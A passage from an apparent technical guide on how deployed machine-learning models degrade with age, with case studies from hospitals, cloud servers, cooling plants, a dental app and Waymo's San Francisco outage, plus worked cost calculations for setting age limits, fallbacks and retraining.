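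Models that predict kidney injury in US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals followed the same pattern. Van Calster and colleagues summarise a study that trained several types of model on patients admitted in 2003 and tested them on patients up to 2012. The models' ability to rank patients by risk stayed fairly stable, with a c-statistic of around 0.75. But every type, from logistic regression to neural networks, overestimated risk by a growing margin, while the actual rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

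The objection to following one model through time is weaker for calibration, because predicted risks can be compared directly with actual outcomes. If a model predicts 7.6% deaths and 2.8% of patients die, the prediction is wrong however hard the period was. But the error may not come from ageing. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* reports on a Latin American heart centre, 2,600 metres above sea level, that used EuroSCORE II, the successor to the original. The centre had 1.9 times as many deaths as predicted in 2019, 4.3 times as many in 2022 and 2.1 times as many in 2025. There was no significant trend over the whole period, although the rise from 2019 to 2022 could by itself be mistaken for fast ageing. Large swings are unsurprising with only 9 to 24 deaths a year, and the model probably never suited that hospital, since its predictions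 were too low from the start.

Comparing old and new models on the same patients is safer. In *Clinical performances of the EuroSCORE II*, a study of one surgical centre, 3.65% of patients died. EuroSCORE II predicted 3.51%, while the full version of the original EuroSCORE predicted 6.60%. The two didn't differ significantly in how well they ranked patients by risk. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* reports that among 2,296 patients treated at a Dutch hospital from 2012 to 2014, the new model ranked patients better, at 0.871 against 0.761 for the full original. The new model underestimated deaths, while the original overestimated them. In both studies, the gap between the models overstates the effect of ageing alone by an unknown amount, because EuroSCORE II changed some of the risk factors as well as using newer data. A strict decay curve would require refitting the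 original model to recent patients.

Even if a model was refitted last week, its calibration can be out of date. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over a five-year training window, the model is calibrated to the middle of the window. Its age is close to zero by the definition used here, but its predicted risks are about two and a half years out of date. A shorter window reduces the lag but leaves fewer patients to learn from.

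A model's alert rate can also change as it ages. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) tested six models on later patients at two German hospitals, each of which had one model for delirium, one for sepsis and one for acute kidney injury. None showed a significant change in how well it ranked patients by risk. At one hospital, though, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share who had sepsis was 1.7% in both years. At the other hospital, the sepsis alert rate stayed near 13%.

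The increase probably occurred because patients' records had grown longer and gave the model more data that could trigger alerts, although the second hospital's records also grew. An analysis that weighed correct alerts against false ones found no significant loss of usefulness at either hospital, but nurses who have to answer 50% more alerts may disagree. For a model like this, the operator should plot both the alert rate and the accuracy against the model's age.

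*Validation is not enough*, a study of several clinical systems in use, found that calibration worsened earlier and more than ranking did. The decline was more closely associated with changes in how data reached the model, such as missing or delayed inputs, than with changes in the patients. If that is typical, a decay curve built from a hospital's archive may understate the decline. Staff have since filled in many of the missing entries, so the simulated old model gets better inputs than the deployed model had.

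### How far decay rates differ

The studies that ran older and newer models on the same cases or over the same days give a sense of the range:

| Task | Difference in age | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting malware | About 1 to 2 months | 60–75% detected | Over 95% detected |
| Finding cheap flight combinations | Up to 6 days | Loses about 0.3% in AUC a day | Retrained daily |
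| Avoiding video stalls | Up to almost 900 days | About 4% more stalling on average | Retrained daily |
| Ranking intensive-care patients by risk of death | 9 years | 0.852 | 0.878 |

The four rows don't all use the same units, so no single monthly decay rate can cover them. Even so, the malware detectors degraded more in a month or two than the ranking of intensive-care patients did in nine years. An operator who uses a decay curve from another field could misjudge the age at which a model needs replacing by a factor of a hundred.

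Models used in the same setting can also age at different rates. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes three models that predict patient outcomes after surgery. They were monitored from 2014 to 2023, and an automatic process adjusted each one when its calibration slipped. The model for deaths needed two adjustments, the pneumonia model four and the hospital readmission model six. The adjustments restored both accuracy and calibration in the readmission model but only stabilised calibration in the other two, so an operator who tracked calibration alone would have thought those two fully repaired.

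### Whether decay is smooth

Those adjustments came in clusters. The readmission model needed two in 2014, none in 2015 or 2016, one each in 2017 and 2018, and two more in 2020. A model with a steady decay rate would have needed adjustments at roughly regular intervals.

Part of the reason may be that relationships in the data can change and later return to what they were. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined 48 characteristics of intensive-care patients in the Polish region of Silesia from 2010 to 2020. For 22 of them, the link with death changed over time, and most of those links rose and fell. A model that learned such a link in 2012 could be wrong in 2015 and right again in 2018. Much of the change reflected which hospitals took part and which patients they treated. After adjustment for both, only six characteristics still had a link with death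 that changed over time.

Seasons can make a model's error rise and fall regularly as it ages. Vela and colleagues found yearly cycles in the errors of models that predicted flight delays and patients' waiting times, although the original data showed no visible seasons. For a neural network that predicted weather, the cycle was stronger after training on three months of data than on a full year. A six-month-old model may therefore do worse than a twelve-month-old one, in which case an operator who tests only ages up to six months would overestimate the rate of decay. Test periods should cover at least a year wherever seasons might matter.

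Average error can also stay flat while individual results get worse. In some of the experiments by Vela and colleagues, the typical error hardly rose with age, but the gap between good and bad outcomes widened. They suggest plotting the probability that a model of a given age still has less than double its original squared error. This curve is more useful than one of average error when a very bad week matters more than a small average loss. The operator can also apply it to the difference between old and new models.

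### What past data can't show about a sudden change

The most abrupt failure in these studies came from a change in staffing. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* tested models that predict which callers will hang up before anyone answers. Models trained before the call centre reorganised its staff scored between 0.32 and 0.38 on calls from the final phase. Guessing would score 0.5, so these models tended to rank the wrong callers as likely to hang up. Models trained after the changes scored 0.72 to 0.77 on the same calls. Adding operational metrics to the inputs raised one of the old models to 0.715, but another to only 0.549.

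A change like this distorts an averaged decay curve. Suppose the staff change on 1 June. In a test on July's calls, every model more than a month old does badly. In a test on September's calls, the drop comes at three months. Averaging the two tests makes the models appear to get gradually worse between one month and three, although they all got worse suddenly on 1 June. The operator can distinguish decay from a one-time event by plotting each test period separately. A drop caused by decay stays at the same age across periods, while one caused by an event stays at the same calendar date, and the age at which it appears doesn't predict when the next model will get worse.

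The older a model is, the more likely it is to have been through a change that ruins it. If each month carries an independent 2% chance of such a change, the chance that at least one has happened is 2% after a month and about 21% after a year. A refresh removes the accumulated risk once the training data include enough cases from after the change.

The 2% is hard to estimate. Suppose an operator has three years of data with no sudden change. If months are independent, that record is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8% a month at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.92³⁶ is about 0.05. At 8% a month, a model would have about a 63% chance of meeting a ruinous change within a year. The same data would produce a reassuringly flat decay curve, and could not be used to estimate how much damage the first such change would do.

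## Choosing what the system does when its model is too old

Whether a halt helps depends on what takes over, so an operator who sets a hard limit also has to choose a fallback. Suppose the bread model reaches its 21-day limit on a Tuesday evening, with no refresh in sight. The chain has seven broad options for Wednesday's order:

| Response | Wednesday's order | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| No output | The order form stays blank | A manager who notices and fills it in |
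| Fixed rules | Last Wednesday's sales | A working sales feed |
| Simpler model | An average of recent Wednesdays, adjusted for the weather | Recent data for the simpler model too |
| Last action held | Tuesday's order again | Demand that changes little from day to day |
| Reduced authority | The old model's order, within 10% of last Wednesday's sales | A sound figure to compare the order with |
| A person | Whatever each shop manager decides | Enough managers with time and knowledge |
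| Earlier snapshot | The order from the previous model | A previous model that is better despite being older |

Reduced authority belongs to a soft limit, and the other six responses belong to a hard one.

Showing a blank in place of an outdated prediction suits systems that advise people. If a hospital's software hides an outdated risk estimate, the doctor can see that it is missing and judge the case without it. The software may not have to hide everything; with EuroSCORE, for example, it could drop the percentage and keep the ranking of patients by risk. A blank is riskier when another program reads the output, since a shop's ordering program might treat a missing number as zero and order no bread.

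Fixed rules are easy to check in advance because people can read them. A simpler model can take more into account, but it also ages. If it trains on the same sales feed as the main model and the feed breaks, both models reach 21 days on the same evening. The simpler model may still be the better choice, because simple models sometimes age better. In Vela and colleagues' experiments, a linear model outlasted a neural network.

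Holding the last action is reasonable when conditions change little during the halt. A heating system can keep its last temperature setting overnight, but a car can't keep its last steering angle for even a few seconds. Tuesday's bread order is probably fine on Wednesday but too small by Saturday.

A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the model. Suppose an expired password stops the nightly retraining, and the ordering program uses the same password to read sales. A rule based on last week's sales then stops working after a week, two weeks before the model reaches its age limit. The chain then needs another fallback that requires no recent data, such as a standard order for each weekday, stored in the shop.

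### Predictions that expire

Microsoft researchers built this kind of layered fallback into SOL, a framework for agents, the small programs that manage cloud servers (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022). Each server in Microsoft's Azure cloud runs agents alongside customers' work. *SOL* describes three agents that learn on the server itself because the patterns they predict last only seconds or less. Customers' work has priority, so an agent can lose its processor time at any moment. When it resumes, its latest prediction may be out of date.

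SOL deals with this by splitting each agent into a learning loop and an acting loop, which run separately:

1. The learning loop collects measurements, discards invalid ones, updates the model and makes a prediction. It attaches an expiry time and puts the prediction in a queue.
2. The acting loop takes each prediction from the queue as soon as it arrives and uses it to choose an action.
3. If no unexpired prediction arrives within a set time, the acting loop takes a safe action that the developer wrote in advance.

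An agent with only one loop can't do the last step, because it does nothing else while it waits for its model.

The learning loop also checks the model's accuracy from time to time. If the model fails the check, or if there is too little valid data, the loop can send a default prediction from a simple rule instead. Default predictions expire too, because the rule needs fresh measurements. An agent can fall back from the model to the simple rule, and from the rule to an action that requires no prediction. The standard bread order stored in each shop would serve the same purpose as that last action.

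Developers also have to write a clean-up function that stops the agent and returns the server to a normal state. Engineers on call can run it without knowing how the agent works, even if the agent has crashed. A hard age limit must also work without relying on the program that runs the old model, because that program may be broken when the model reaches the limit.

### Three agents with different fallbacks

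The right response to a missing prediction depends on what happens while the last action stays in force. The three agents differ in this respect, so Wang and colleagues gave them different waits and different safe actions:

| Agent | What it controls | Longest wait | Action without a valid prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | Processor speed | 5 seconds | Return to the nominal speed |
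| SmartHarvest | Lending of idle processor cores | 100 milliseconds | Return all the cores |
| SmartMemory | Which data stay in fast memory | None needed | Leave the data where they are |

SmartOverclock runs processors above their nominal speed when that helps a customer's work. A few seconds at the wrong speed only waste some power, so the agent can wait up to five of its one-second learning cycles.

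SmartHarvest lends out idle processor cores that belong to one group of customers, and has to return them before their owners need them. It predicts demand for the next 25 milliseconds. If it keeps the cores too long, the owners' programs slow down, so it waits for only four learning cycles.

SmartMemory moves rarely used data into slower, cheaper memory. A late prediction does no immediate harm because the existing arrangement usually remains good for a while. If a separate check finds that more than 20% of memory accesses go to the slow memory, the agent moves up to 100 of the busiest blocks of data back.

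SmartMemory also operates with reduced authority when its measurements become unreliable. It normally keeps the blocks that account for 80% of memory accesses in fast memory and treats the rest as candidates for slow memory. With unreliable measurements, it keeps the busiest 95% of blocks in fast memory and treats only the other 5% as candidates. On a workload that Wang and colleagues designed to be hard to learn, SmartMemory met its performance target 90% of the time with all its safeguards and 66% of the time without them.

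### What happened when predictions came late

Wang and colleagues tested the split into two loops by delaying the learning loop for 30 seconds. They gave SmartOverclock a workload that alternated between bursts of computing and idle periods, and started the delay just as a burst ended. An agent that did nothing until the next prediction arrived left the idle processors overclocked for the full 30 seconds and used 36% more power. The SOL version returned them to the nominal speed after 5 seconds and used 3% more power.

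The SmartHarvest experiment injected one-second delays while the owners' demand for cores was rising. Blocking during the delay raised latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish, by up to 30%. The SOL version had no better information during the delay, but it returned the cores to their owners, which cut the increase by up to a factor of three.

These tests ran on a single server, with delays at the worst possible moments, so they show that the mechanism works but not how much it would save in a data centre. Wang and colleagues considered one server enough because the agents on different servers don't depend on each other. That is true in normal operation, but a faulty software release could stop the learning loops on thousands of servers at once, and a test on one server can't show what happens when they all return their cores together.

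Expiry times also don't catch predictions that are new and wrong. In another test, Wang and colleagues broke SmartOverclock's model so that it always chose the highest speed. On a disk-limited workload, which gains nothing from a faster processor, power use rose by 268% without the accuracy check and by 18% with it. The broken model's predictions arrived on time, so an expiry check alone would have accepted them all.

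### From expiring predictions to expiring models

SOL limits the age of its predictions but not of its models. This makes little difference in SOL, because the learning loop updates the model just before each prediction, so a recent prediction normally comes from a recent model. When training runs separately, however, checking a prediction's age can miss an old model. For example, a bread model with 40-day-old data still produces a new forecast every evening, and each forecast would pass the check.

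An operator can cover both by giving each prediction the earlier of two expiry times:

expiry = min(t + w, d + L),

where t is the time of the prediction, w is how long a prediction stays useful, d is the date of the newest training data and L is the age limit. Suppose the bread model's newest data date from day 0, the limit is 21 days, and a forecast is useful for two days. A forecast made on day 10 expires on day 12. One made on day 20 expires on day 21, because the model reaches its limit before the forecast would otherwise have run out. The ordering program only has to compare one date with the clock.

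### Handing control back to fixed rules

Fixed rules are an especially good fallback when they ran the system before the model did. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that DeepMind and Google developed with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. The controller learned from the results of earlier decisions how to cool a building with less energy. Every five minutes, it chose settings such as the cooling plant's water temperatures and pump flows. The researchers tried it on a university campus and in a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic.

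The fallback was Trane's rule-based program, which controlled each plant by default. An operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the learned controller's settings. Control returned to the rules automatically when the learned controller had violated a constraint, such as a temperature limit, by more than a tolerable amount, or when it found no action that satisfied all the constraints. Either company could also shut off the learned controller manually, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

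Luo and colleagues list no trigger based on the model's age. They retrained the model every day, but if retraining had stopped, then under the automatic triggers they list, the old model would have kept running until it violated a constraint or ran out of permitted actions. An old model could have become inaccurate because the plant changed over time. Dirt and mineral deposits slowly make chillers less efficient, and cleaning restores the efficiency at once. Temperature sensor readings also drift, then jump when someone recalibrates the sensors. An alert on model age would have been easy to add.

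The team knew how good its fallback was because it alternated daily between the learned controller and the rules for three months at each site. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within the comfort limits about as often as the rules did. The rules were a strong alternative because engineers had tuned them while preparing the buildings for the trial. Alternating also gave the fallback regular use, which an emergency-only fallback doesn't get, so a fault in it would probably have come to light within days.

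Halting an old model doesn't undo the decisions it has already made. If the bread model over-orders on its last day, the shops start their first day under the fallback with too much bread. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover from their comparison because the previous controller's decisions still affected the plant.

If a halt had left the rules in control for months, the next model would also have had little recent data to learn from. The rules kept the settings nearly constant, so their records contained little evidence about what other settings would do. Models trained on those records often predicted energy use without taking the settings into account. The researchers eventually trained only on data from the learned controller, although they had roughly ten times as much from the rules.

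Any policy that learns from the results of its own actions can have this problem. SmartOverclock limits it by continuing to update its model and try random speeds while the accuracy check is failing, so that the model can recover. A bread model depends less on its own orders, because customers buy bread whether the model or the fallback ordered it. But if the fallback orders too little and the shop sells out by noon, the sales record shows only how much bread the shop had. SmartHarvest discards similar data from times when the owners are using every core, because those measurements can't show whether the owners needed more.

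### A standby controller with guarantees

The Simplex architecture is a general engineering design for handing control to something safer. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, summarise it as a high-performance controller and a high-assurance controller, with a switch between them that depends on a monitored condition. Engineers can then deploy a component that they can't verify, as long as they have verified the part that constrains it.

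Model age could be one of the monitored conditions. The operator knows days or weeks ahead when it will trigger, which is an advantage over most other conditions. A temperature can cross its limit at any moment, but a model that is 15 days old today will be 21 days old in six days unless it is refreshed. The operator can use that time to check the standby controller and choose a good moment for the switch.

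The standby has to both prevent harm and do the job. Qin and colleagues learned this from a safety layer they built for simulated robot arms, which replaced forbidden movements with no movement. It removed 98–100% of the safety violations on five of six tasks, but the robots completed none of the six because the layer stopped them on most steps. An age limit can likewise look better than it is if operators count the bad decisions that a halt prevents and ignore the work that no longer gets done.

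### Reusing the last schedule

Holding the last action can work for longer if the system has planned ahead. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 79 participants each spent 70 days using *Oralytics*, a phone app that sends people prompts to brush their teeth well. Twice a day, a learned policy decided whether to send a prompt. The policy updated every Sunday using data from all participants.

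Each morning, the service produced a schedule for the next 70 days for every participant, although the next day's schedule would normally replace it. If a new schedule didn't reach someone's phone, the app followed the last one it had received. If the service couldn't construct a proper schedule, each prompt had a 0.5 probability of being sent. If data were missing or malformed, the service stored them but left them out of the policy's updates.

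All three fallbacks ran during the trial. The service went down on two days in November 2023 and two in January 2024, and 23 or 24 participants relied on their last schedule each time. The system used random schedules on three days, for seven participants in total. App data was missing on eight days, for one participant each time.

The researchers fixed these responses in advance mainly so that other scientists could repeat the trial, which improvised repairs would have made harder. Because the random schedule leaves it to chance who gets a prompt, researchers can also use the data to compare brushing with and without one. This is an advantage over fixed rules like those in the cooling plants.

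The reused schedules were probably good enough, because each outage lasted only two days and a badly timed prompt does little harm. But Trella and colleagues report only how often each fallback ran, not how well people brushed under it. A schedule could also become much older than two days, because the app collected a new one only when the participant opened the app. Someone who ignored it for a month could keep receiving prompts from a month-old schedule. SOL's default predictions have expiry times to prevent this kind of prolonged reuse. Operators should set an age limit for stored plans as well as for the models that produce them.

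### Why rolling back conflicts with an age limit

After a bad software release, engineers often restore the previous version, which usually brings back a state they know works. Qin and colleagues point out that restoring a learned component is less dependable, because the environment it worked in may have changed since its training.

If the live model is too old, rolling back usually makes the problem worse, because the previous snapshot is even older. The main exceptions are seasonal, such as rolling back to last December's snapshot in Christmas week.

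The two safeguards can also conflict when age isn't the original problem. Suppose the live bread model is 19 days old when engineers repair the pipeline and release a new snapshot. The new snapshot orders twice as many rolls as the shops can sell, so two days later the engineers restore the old model. It is now 21 days old, and the hard limit halts it at once. The chain has to use its fallback, even though the old model was working well two days earlier.

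Counting age from deployment only hides the conflict, because the restored model would start again at zero and could run for another 21 days, until its data were 42 days old. It is better to keep counting from the model's newest data and allow one short extension after a rollback, perhaps three days, if the old model still beats the fallback on recent cases. The engineers can use that time to repair the new snapshot.

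Stricter checks before release reduce the need for rollbacks, but they can make the live model older. Qin and colleagues tested this trade-off with simulated robots, using 12 deliberately worsened versions of a component. Their release check rejected all 12, which its settings nearly guaranteed, but also 22.5% of the good versions. A separate detector, meant to trigger a rollback after release, caught only nine of the 12.

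If the bread model's validation wrongly rejected 22.5% of good snapshots, independently each night, it would reject three in a row about three times a year. Each time, the seven-day alert would go off even though the data and training were fine. An operator who sees such alerts should examine the validation before raising the age limit.

### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping a system partway through a task can cause harm, even if halting seems cautious. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street, some in the middle of intersections.

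Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they can go. Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator in a filing that the cars wait for an answer, which usually comes promptly. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first public account, adds that Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

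Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, which delayed the answers. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. The company's records contain 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't proceed without help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

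*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Another car blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of that time on hold, including much of one 53-minute call. The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that its records weren't designed to measure the cars' effects, which are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

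Model age played no part in these stops. But an age limit could cause a similar failure, because it can halt more machines at once than people can promptly help. If 800 cars run the same snapshot, they all reach the limit in the same minute. If 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to help a car, together they can help 40 cars a minute. They could easily handle ten requests a minute, but if all 800 cars sent one at once, the last car would wait 20 minutes.

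Communication can also fail. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of stranded cars could block emergency services after an earthquake. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. In either case, the operator's fallback must let the car get out of the way without help.

Suspending the service didn't clear the streets immediately. Most of the incidents reported to the city occurred between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. The company instructed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as having no power, so that cars there send fewer requests. The second change makes the cars rely more on their onboard software and less on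 the fallback.

The operator knows in advance when a model will reach its age limit, so it has more time to prepare than it would for a power cut. If a car's model will reach its limit tomorrow, the operator can keep the car at the depot after tonight's last trip so that the limit doesn't take effect on the road. The operator can also spread the limits over several days, so that only part of the fleet is out of service at first and people have time to find out why the refreshes stopped. If a car reaches the limit during a trip, it should keep using the model, perhaps at a lower speed, until it has finished the trip or parked somewhere safe.

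## Setting the limit from the costs of halting and of running on

Once an operator has a decay curve and a tested fallback, they can set a hard limit mostly by comparing the two in the same units. While refreshes are missing, the system should act each day on either the old model or the fallback, whichever has the higher expected value that day. If the old model's value falls steadily and the fallback's stays the same, the basic rule is to halt at the break-even age, after which the old model is worse than the fallback.

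Let V(a) be the expected daily value of acting on a model of age a, and let F be the daily value of the fallback. The limit is the lowest age at which V(a) < F.

The rule doesn't use the value of a fresh model, though that value matters when the operator decides how much to spend on restoring refreshes. The rule works only if the old model's value keeps falling. If a model gets better again at Christmas, its value may cross the fallback's several times, and no single age limit will be right all year.

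### A worked example

Suppose a courier firm uses a model to decide which parcels each van carries and in what order. The firm retrains it every night. The fallback is fixed rules that give each van the same streets every day. On past data, a model that is *a* days old saves the firm £(100 − 8*a*) a day compared with the rules, so the saving falls to zero at 12.5 days. At 12 days the model still saves £4 a day, and at 13 days it loses £4 a day.

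That calculation covers only gradual decay. An old model may also fail badly without anyone noticing. If the city closes a bridge, for example, the model might send vans towards it for days before anyone works out why parcels are late. Suppose such a failure costs £10,000, and its chance on any day is 0.1% times the model's age in days, so 0.5% at five days. The expected cost is then 0.001 × a × 10,000 = £10a per day. The model's advantage over the rules falls to 100 − 8a − 10a = 100 − 18a, and the break-even age falls to 5.6 days.

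Including a rare failure has therefore more than halved the limit, although the firm may never have seen one. The estimate of its chance is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. If the chance is half the estimate, the advantage is 100 − 13a and break-even is 7.7 days. If it is double, the advantage is 100 − 28a and break-even is 3.6 days. If better monitoring caught failures early enough to halve their cost, the limit would also be 7.7 days. The rules may fail unnoticed too, in which case only the difference between the two risks belongs in the calculation.

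If the firm had never built the fallback rules, a halt would leave the drivers to sort the parcels themselves, which is worth £500 a day less than using the rules. The firm should then keep running the model until 100 − 18a = −500, which is at about 33 days.

| What the calculation includes | Daily advantage of running on | Break-even age |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual decay, with fixed rules as the fallback | 100 − 8a | 12.5 days |
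| Unnoticed failures as well | 100 − 18a | 5.6 days |
| The same, but halting means an outage | 600 − 18a | 33 days |

The model is equally bad on day 20 with or without a fallback, but without one the firm has to keep using it. If retraining stalled for 33 days, running the old model from day 6 to day 33 would cost £7,028 more than using the fallback rules, so it would be worth paying roughly that much to have the rules ready before such a stall.

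A small error in the limit costs little, because halting and running on are worth almost the same near break-even. When the advantage of running on falls by £18 a day, a limit set x days too early or too late loses about ½ × x × 18x = £9x², if the stall lasts long enough for the difference to matter. A two-day error costs £36 and a ten-day error costs £900. A rough decay curve is therefore usually enough, as long as operators haven't left out a large cost such as the unnoticed failures.

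### When the changeover itself costs money

Switching between the model and the fallback often costs money. The courier firm might have to reprint route sheets, brief the drivers and later undo it all. If a halt costs £200 in total, including the return to the model, the firm should compare that with what it would lose by running the old model until it is refreshed.

At 8 days old, the model is worth 18 × 8 − 100 = £44 a day less than the rules. The loss is £62 on day 9, £80 on day 10 and £98 on day 11. If a refresh will arrive in two days, the firm loses 44 + 62 = £106 by running on, so it should keep the old model. If the refresh will arrive in four days, the firm loses 44 + 62 + 80 + 98 = £284 by running on, so it should halt.

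The same sum gives the age at which halting starts to pay for each repair time:

| Days until the refresh | Halt at age | Loss from running on from that age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 days | £206 |
| 2 | 11 days | £214 |
| 3 | 9 days | £240 |
| 4 | 7 days | £212 |
| 5 | 6 days | £220 |

With the table, a firm can also avoid the common mistake of waiting day after day because engineers say every morning that the repair is two days away. That estimate is a good reason to wait at age 8, but if the engineers still give it at age 11, the firm should halt even if it believes them.

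Often nobody knows when the refresh will arrive. Suppose it has a probability p of arriving each night. Halting today costs £200. Waiting a day costs today's loss, 18a − 100, and leaves a probability 1 − p of facing the £200 tomorrow. Waiting is better if

(18a − 100) + 200(1 − p) < 200, which simplifies to 18a − 100 < 200p.

The firm should therefore halt once the day's loss exceeds the changeover cost times p, the chance that the refresh arrives overnight. With p = 0.3, this product is £60 and the threshold is 8.9 days, so the firm halts on day 9. If nobody is working on the repair, p is zero and the threshold returns to 5.6 days.

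If the firm can't estimate p either, it can add up the daily losses and halt just before the total would pass £200. The losses on days 6 to 9 total £140, and day 10 would bring them to £220, so it halts on day 10. The worst outcome is then £140 in losses plus the £200 changeover. That is less than twice the £200 the firm would have paid by halting on day 6, the best choice in hindsight.

A person can update such a decision every morning, but an automatic limit is based on one fixed assumption about repair times, which the operator should write down next to the limit. A nine-day limit that made sense when engineers fixed a third of stalls each night will be too long if the team shrinks and repairs take weeks.

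### How often failed runs would trigger the limit

A few failed runs in a row can also trigger a limit while the model is still good. Suppose 5% of the courier's nightly runs fail, and the firm halts after three missed runs. The data are one day old when a new snapshot goes live, so after three missed runs they are four days old. At that age the model is still worth 100 − 18 × 4 = £28 a day more than the rules, so every halt at this limit is a false halt.

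If failures are independent, the rate is easy to work out. The limit takes effect on a night that completes a run of three failures after a success:

- The probability on any night is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.00012.
- Over 365 nights that makes 0.043 a year, or about once in 23 years.

But failures are rarely independent. An expired password that stops Monday's run will stop Tuesday's too, unless someone replaces it. Suppose 5% of nights still fail overall, but each failure persists to the next night with probability 0.7:

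- Each failed night has a 0.3 chance of being the last in its streak, so streaks occur at a rate of 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 a night, or about 5.5 a year.
- A streak reaches its third night with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
- The limit therefore takes effect 5.5 × 0.49 = 2.7 times a year.

That is about 60 times as often, with the same failure rate. Both pipelines fail on about 18 nights a year, so a monthly report that counted failed runs would show no difference. But the failures form about 17 separate streaks in the first case and five or six in the second. An operator should therefore look up the lengths of past streaks in the log before choosing a limit.

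| Limit | Age at the halt | Independent failures | Persistent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 missed runs | 4 days | Once in 23 years | 2.7 times a year |
| 5 missed runs | 6 days | Once in 9,200 years | 1.3 times a year |
| 8 missed runs | 9 days | Once in 74 million years | Once in 2.2 years |

No password or sales feed is as reliable as the figures in the third column imply, so the assumption behind them is doubtful. The last row shows the limit that the changeover calculation gave for a 30% chance of repair each night. At that limit, the deployed model would halt every two years or so, which seems tolerable. Even the persistent model is too simple for many teams. If nobody works at weekends, a run that breaks on Friday night will also fail on Saturday and Sunday, and a limit of three missed runs will halt the deployed model before anyone has looked at the fault.

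An alert after three missed runs would be reasonable in the same system. It would interrupt an engineer about three times a year, each time for a real fault in the pipeline, and leave five more nights for repairs before the nine-day halt.

Some limits are so tight that they take effect even when nothing fails. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (Rajula, 2026) gives the minimum age of a model's input features. Let L be the time new data take to reach the store, W the interval between recalculations of the feature, and d the delay in reading it. The feature's age is L + d just after a recalculation and rises to at most L + W + d just before the next. A limit below L + d can never be met, whatever the fallback.

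In a simulation with five features, Rajula replaced any over-age feature with its last acceptable value and compared the decisions with those that perfectly fresh data would have produced. With limits at 52% of the maximum age, 0.4% of decisions were wrong. At 50%, 92% were wrong, because every feature was permanently over its limit. A safe limit could also become unsafe if recalculation jobs arrived faster than the computers could process them. Feature ages then rose, and the error rate again jumped to 92%.

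A model retrained on a schedule has the same kind of floor and ceiling, and they are easy to measure wrongly. Rajula's simulation at first read each feature at a fixed point in its cycle. It always read the fastest feature just after a recalculation, so at one setting that feature never appeared over its limit. On real equipment, where reads came at arbitrary moments, the feature was over its limit in 60% of requests. An operator who records a model's age only when a new snapshot goes live will similarly see only the youngest ages.

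### What research on retraining decisions supplies

Researchers have studied in more detail the related question of when to pay for a new model. The break-even rule needs ways to estimate what an old model costs and to make a decision when that estimate is uncertain, and their methods supply both.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) presents CARA, a method for deciding after each batch of data whether to keep the model or retrain it. CARA estimates the cost of staleness on the cases that users ask about. For example, if the price of studio flats changes but a property firm's customers only ask about mansions, the old model serves them almost as well as before. For each query, CARA measures the old model's mistakes on recent labelled cases, giving more weight to cases that resemble the query. It then does the same with data from the time of training. The staleness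 cost is the increase from the earlier figure to the recent one.

The operator has to state the cost of retraining in the same units, for example by treating five seconds of training as equal to 150 wrong predictions, so that CARA can compare the two costs. One version of CARA retrains when the current staleness cost passes a threshold. Another retrains when the total staleness cost since the last retraining passes a threshold, much as the courier firm adds up its losses when it can't predict the repair. A third retrains at a fixed interval. CARA chooses the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest total cost on past data.

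On Australian electricity price data, the threshold version retrained 2.4 times on average, while ADWIN, a standard drift detector, retrained 20 times. The threshold version was less accurate, at 68% against 72%, but its total cost was only 8% above the best possible in hindsight, against 286% for ADWIN. The fixed-interval version is the closest to an age rule, and it had the highest total cost of the three versions in seven of nine tests. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) argues that calendar retraining is "rarely a decision rule" because it ignores the cost of waiting. But CARA gets labelled data with every batch. A lender that waits a year for outcomes can't calculate a current staleness cost, and its model's age may be the best substitute it has.

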